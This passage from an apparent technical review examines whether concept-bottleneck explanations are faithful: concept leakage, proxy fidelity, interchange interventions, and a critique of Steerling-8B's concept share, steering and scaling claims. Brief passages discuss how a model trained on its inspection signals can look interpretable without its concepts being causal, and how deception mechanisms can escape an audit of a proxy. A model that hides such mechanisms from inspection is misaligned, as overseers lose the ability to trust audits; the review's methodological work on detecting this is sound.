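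Hard scores are the simplest fix, since rounding removes the small variations that made the parity experiment work. But rounding also discards uncertainty. If a photograph is too blurred to show the wings, a score of 0.5 is useful, and rounding it to 0 or 1 would be misleading. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty without the leak. They ran the concept predictor many times with some of its neurons switched off at random, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded results. On artificial data where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the target, this raised accuracy from 52% to 95%. On the parity task without the relevant digits, accuracy stayed at 50%. The average is a continuous number, so it could in principle leak information too, but it seems not to have in these tests.

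Other repairs are meant to make hard scores more accurate. Autoregressive models predict the concepts one at a time, taking earlier predictions into account, and stochastic models learn how the concepts vary together. Almudévar and colleagues compared both with their own method on three sets of photographs, leaving out some of the available concepts.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
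| Ordinary network without concepts | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Soft concepts | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Two-way prediction, mild penalty | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Two-way prediction, strict penalty | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

Models with soft concepts are almost as accurate as an ordinary network, which is suspicious when the list of concepts is incomplete. The repairs that restrict the information more tightly usually lower accuracy by one to five points, and in one case by more than eleven. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard these losses as a failure, since a model that stops using unlabelled information should become less accurate.

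However, lower accuracy doesn't guarantee that the leak is gone. On CIFAR-10, the strict penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, but the variables' information about the omitted concepts fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% of the uncertainty about them. The autoregressive and stochastic models leave about as much extra information in their internal variables as the ordinary concept model does, but they keep it from the label predictor by passing on only rounded concepts.

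The performance lost by avoiding leakage depends mostly on how much the concept list leaves out. With 22 bird concepts, the loss was 26 points. With a complete list, it should be very small, because the concepts would already contain all the information needed to predict the label.

An explicit side channel, such as the unlabelled remainder in the language models of Madsen and colleagues, avoids the loss of accuracy and gives the extra information a separate place. Researchers can then replace the side channel's contents with their average and measure how far the accuracy falls. But extra information can still get into the concept variables, as Mahinpei and colleagues found when they included a spare variable.

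## When does reading the bottleneck reveal what the model computes?

An explanation is faithful to a model to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the model's output. An explanation read from a constrained network can be faithful to that network but not to the unconstrained network it replaces, and showing each kind of faithfulness requires different evidence. Leakage and bypass can make an explanation wrong about the constrained network itself, while adaptation can make it wrong about the unconstrained network even when it is right about the constrained one.

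### Matching outputs, edits and steps

Some researchers call a simple model faithful if its outputs match those of a complex one. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) applies this definition to a neural network that predicts the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. The researchers trained 8,922 simpler models, one for each code, to reproduce the network's predictions rather than the true codes.

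Madsen and colleagues ask for more. By their definition, a faithful explanation also predicts what happens when someone edits the model. If Δℓ is the change in the output after an edit, and Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts without running the edited model, then

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

for some small tolerance ξ. The edits also have to be of a kind that the model met in training, since its reaction to a completely unfamiliar state may say little about how it normally works. The definition always refers to a particular set of edits, so an explanation can be faithful for some edits and not for others.

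An even stricter standard requires the explanation to go through the same steps as the model. This is hard to establish for a proxy, a more readable model that stands in for the one being studied. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Even a proxy that matches every output may contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and someone explains that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Another network could start with b + c and get the same answer every time. To tell them apart, researchers can use an interchange intervention, which Barez and colleagues consider a promising remedy. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 5, 1, 2, and copy the activations that supposedly hold s from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, s changes from 3 to 6 and the output changes from 6 to 9. If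 those activations held b + c instead, the output would be 4.

The researchers have to decide which activations correspond to s, and if they try enough candidates, one may match by luck. They should therefore confirm the match on numbers they didn't use in the search.

### When only the constrained model is in use

The medical-codes paper adds that if a simpler model performs well enough, an expert may prefer it to the original. If a hospital makes this switch, the original is no longer used to make decisions, so patients and doctors don't need to know how it worked. The same argument would apply to a language model with a built-in bottleneck if its developer deploys it.

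The argument is sound, but it applies only under three conditions. The hospital has to stop using the original model entirely, even for difficult cases where the simpler model does worse. The explanation has to describe the exact version in use, because further training can change how a model computes. The explanation also has to be faithful to the constrained model. The bird classifiers that named the right species from mostly wrong concepts did not meet this condition, because their explanations misrepresented how the classifiers worked.

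Safety audits often can't rely on this argument, because people use the unconstrained model. Barez and colleagues point out that even if researchers search a readable proxy and find no mechanism that produces deception, the original model may still have one, since it can produce the same outputs in a different way.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The bracket networks of Friedman and colleagues, described earlier, also show what a simplified model can miss. Each network used vectors of only 32 numbers and was trained on 200,000 bracket strings. Plots of the strongest directions in these vectors suggested a simple algorithm in which the first of the two layers computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second looks back for the latest open bracket at the same depth.

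To test such readings, Friedman and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions. They also sorted the vectors that determine attention into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Both simplified versions matched the original model closely on familiar bracket patterns but less closely on new patterns and deeper nesting.

There is always an even number of other brackets between an opening bracket and its partner, and the networks strongly represented whether a depth was odd or even. The simplified networks' errors suggest that they kept this signal but represented the exact depth less precisely, since they often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by two. The simplified network with eight dimensions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly, although neither had trained on strings deeper than ten.

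A simplified network can also outperform the original. On the most deeply nested strings, the original networks predicted only about 75% of closing brackets correctly, and forcing the second layer to attend to a single position raised this slightly. The modified version matched the original's behavior on every other test, so a researcher who had skipped the deeper strings would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

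Someone deploying the simplified network loses accuracy from the first mismatch and gains it from the second, but both are errors if the simplified network is meant to explain the original.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the original and simplified models agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement did not clearly differ on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because other clues in real code help identify the right bracket. The head most sensitive to simplification copied words from earlier in the text. Reducing its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

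The data used to build the simplification may be part of the problem. In the bracket experiments, Friedman and colleagues chose the dimensions and clusters using 1,000 training strings, so they could easily have missed directions that matter only at greater nesting depths. More varied data might help, but a feature can be essential on new inputs and still account for little of the variation in the activations.

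Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. Barez and colleagues describe a related weakness in steering vectors, which are directions researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector found on one dataset often works less well on related tasks.

### A language model with named concepts

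People use the constrained network in the language model Steerling-8B, so the question is whether the model's explanations are faithful to that network. Madsen and colleagues developed it at Guide Labs, and the figures below are the company's own. The model has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64.

At each position, the last transformer layer produces a vector h. An ordinary model multiplies h by the output weights W_y of each token y to get that token's logit. Steerling-8B first splits the vector into three parts:

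h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts. These come from a list of 33,732 that an automated pipeline compiled from the training text. The second, û, does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder ε is whatever is left of h. In the finished model, up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position. Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, each logit splits in the same way:

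ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the concept "football" has a strength of 0.8, and at full strength its vector would add 2.5 to the logit of "goal", so it contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If the known concepts together contribute 4, the unknown concepts 3 and the remainder 1, the logit is 8.

This split is exact, but any set of vectors would give an exact split as long as the remainder makes up the difference. If someone replaced the "football" vector with a random one, the remainder would change to compensate. The output layer receives

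k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

so in a run that nobody edits, the concept terms cancel out. The finished model makes the same predictions as it would with the concept layer removed.

The layer does affect training. Randomly deleting parts of the remainder encourages the network to put useful information where the concepts can capture it. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and no remainder, its predictions were much worse, so they kept the remainder. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Steerling-8B's modest performance loss is therefore the loss from a bottleneck that information can bypass through the remainder.

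### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it |
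| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of edit |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its variable encodes |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation states the remainder |

The concept variables meet the nativeness condition in the sense that they sit between the transformer and the output layer. But a variable that the model adds and then subtracts again takes part in the computation only in a weak sense. A better test would be to set the remainder to zero in the trained model and measure how much worse the model predicts. The model should be fairly well prepared for this, since training already removes parts of the remainder.

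The predicted effect of editing a concept matches the actual effect exactly if the person editing it holds the remainder fixed. For example, lowering "football" from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the logit of "goal" by exactly 1.25. This follows from the arithmetic, so it would be just as true of a random vector with a made-up name. If the model recalculated the remainder after the edit, the logit wouldn't change. The exact prediction also covers only the immediate logits, because once the edit leads to a different word, the transformer processes a different text.

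The validity of a test depends on the edit it uses. Masking words is a reasonable way to test which words in the input mattered to a model trained to fill in masks. The transformer was not initially trained with concept vectors added to its activations, and the steering experiments described below worked less well as a result.

The evidence for interpretation is mixed. In a study of the labels, people saw the words that were unusually common in texts tagged with a concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison, they rated the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. So the labels describe the tagged texts fairly well, but the study didn't examine the variables inside the model.

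Another measure is based on the model itself. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens its vector promotes most, and a language model rated how well they fit the label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The ratings depend on which tokens a concept promotes, not on what activates it, so they would miss a leak such as the gender information in "sports" described earlier.

A low error in detecting concepts is also less informative than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The average loss was about 0.002 nats per concept. The automatic labeller assigned about eight concepts to each held-out passage. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability would have a loss of about 0.0023 nats.

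### What the 0.876 includes

For coverage, Madsen and colleagues report a concept share of 0.876 after the main stages of training. They calculate it as

share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over predictions. It is easy to read this as 88% of the prediction coming from concepts that a person can name. But the formula adds the known and unknown concepts together, and the unknown ones had no labels during training. A share of 0.876 is compatible with most of the contribution coming from unknown concepts.

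Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation. Suppose the known concepts add 6 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The concept share is 11/12, or about 92%, although the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a concept that added 5 to every token's logit would raise the share without affecting any prediction.

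In smaller test models, the share also depended on a design choice that hardly affected performance. It was about 0.90 with a full set of vectors for the unknown concepts and about 0.80 with a compressed set. Results would be more informative if they listed the three parts separately, along with the loss in performance when each is removed.

### Do the concepts cause anything?

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post published before the technical report, warned that the model's training could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Training rewards the model for concept scores that match the labels. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

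The cancellation of the concept terms gives some support to this worry. Madsen and colleagues' main answer is that people can intervene on the concepts. To steer the model towards a concept, they add the concept's vector to the activations from some layer onward. A language model then scores the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and, separately, on its quality.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
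|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 |

These results show that the vectors have an effect. On the 72 concepts tested, steering changed the text more than a description in the prompt did. However, roughly a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the model never having seen such edits in training.

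The model was then trained to respond to steering. Whenever a concept's vector was added, one loss rewarded the model for activating that concept, and another rewarded words typical of it. This is a sensible way to make a model controllable, but it makes successful steering weaker evidence about how the model works without steering. Steering also changes activations before the concept layer, where the exact split of the logits no longer predicts the result. Ordinary language models also respond to steering vectors.

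Attempts to suppress a concept showed that a vector can have effects its label doesn't describe. Subtracting the effect of "academic and commercial publishing" from the logits promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues solved this by subtracting only from the tokens that the concept promotes.

Researchers could address this worry more directly by removing a concept's normal contribution from h without letting the remainder replace it. If the model normally uses "football", its predictions about football should get worse and its other predictions should mostly stay the same.

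### Is the cost a fixed offset?

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size average 57.8%. Its average is about 11% lower in relative terms, close to the roughly 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The most similar is probably LLaDA 8B, which also generates text by diffusion, used about twice the compute, and averages 61.8%. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the gap was wider on a different set of tests, where Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and five other models averaged 45.4%.

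These models differ in their training data and many other respects, so comparing them can't isolate how much the concept layer hurts performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer. Their fitted curves have different slopes, although they summarise the result as a "fixed offset", with the same slope and a small constant gap in loss.

| Model | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Estimated irreducible loss (90% interval) |
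|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues don't believe that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ones without, although the trend implies it. Every model with concepts has the same long list of them, which takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the small models and makes the improvement with size look too steep. But if the small models exaggerate the gap, they are also a poor guide to its size in larger models.

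The estimates of irreducible loss point to the same problem. Two models that predict the same text should have about the same irreducible loss if their losses are measured the same way, but the estimates differ by about 0.7 nats in each pair. The intervals are wide, especially for diffusion with concepts.

The range of compute is narrow as well. The runs without concepts span a factor of about 17, and the runs with concepts a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly within the tested range, but they don't establish that the gap stays the same at 8 billion parameters. Measuring the gap at that size would require training an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

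### Before the concept layer

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, so even a perfect account of it would leave out how those layers compute the concepts. Such an account might show that "football" raised the logit of "goal", but not how the earlier layers detected that the passage was about football. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim the whole model is understandable, and that their guarantee covers only specified kinds of question.

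In arithmetic, the named concepts can leave out what determines the answer. Suppose the model correctly completes "17 × 23 =" with 391. A concept such as "multiplication" has a single vector, so at a given strength it favours the same tokens in every multiplication problem and can't explain why the model wrote 391 rather than 381. The information that distinguishes the two must be in the unknown concepts, the remainder, or small differences in the strengths of named concepts, which would be leakage. In any case, the multiplication itself took place in earlier layers.

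The model can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues note that this resemblance doesn't show that those texts caused the output.

### Tests of a constrained model's explanations

No single test covers both the constrained model and the original, but several tests can each rule out a particular mistake.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
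|---|---|---|
| Keep only the parts in the explanation, with all weights frozen | The omitted parts were necessary on the tested inputs | The remaining parts may work differently from the explanation |
| Change matching variables in both models and compare the effects | The variables have no effect, or different effects in the two models | Other paths that nobody edited |
| Repeat both tests on unfamiliar inputs | The match holds only on familiar data | Kinds of input that nobody tried |
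| Train again from different random seeds | The explanation is an accident of one training run | A bias that every run shares |
| Measure what the explanation leaves out | A short list of concepts hides a large omission | Extra information inside a named concept |

To test a claim about Steerling-8B itself, researchers should start by removing the remainder and editing the concepts. If the claim is about an unconstrained model, they need to edit both that model and the bottlenecked one, for example by using the bridges between sparse and dense networks. Random dictionaries are a useful control in either case.

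Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations less arbitrary, because every training run has to use the same terms. Two runs with different seeds can still attribute the same prediction to different concepts, and both explanations could be right about their own models. The disagreement becomes a problem only when someone uses one of these explanations to explain a third model, or language models in general.

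Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of a model an analysis covered and wording the conclusion to match. If researchers look for signs of deception in only the highest-scoring 10% of components and find none, they should say that they found none in those components, rather than that the model has no mechanism for deception.

Even thorough work on a small network can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 worked out an algorithm that small networks seemed to use for a family of mathematical operations. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. All three teams studied the original networks directly, rather than a proxy that might have computed something else.
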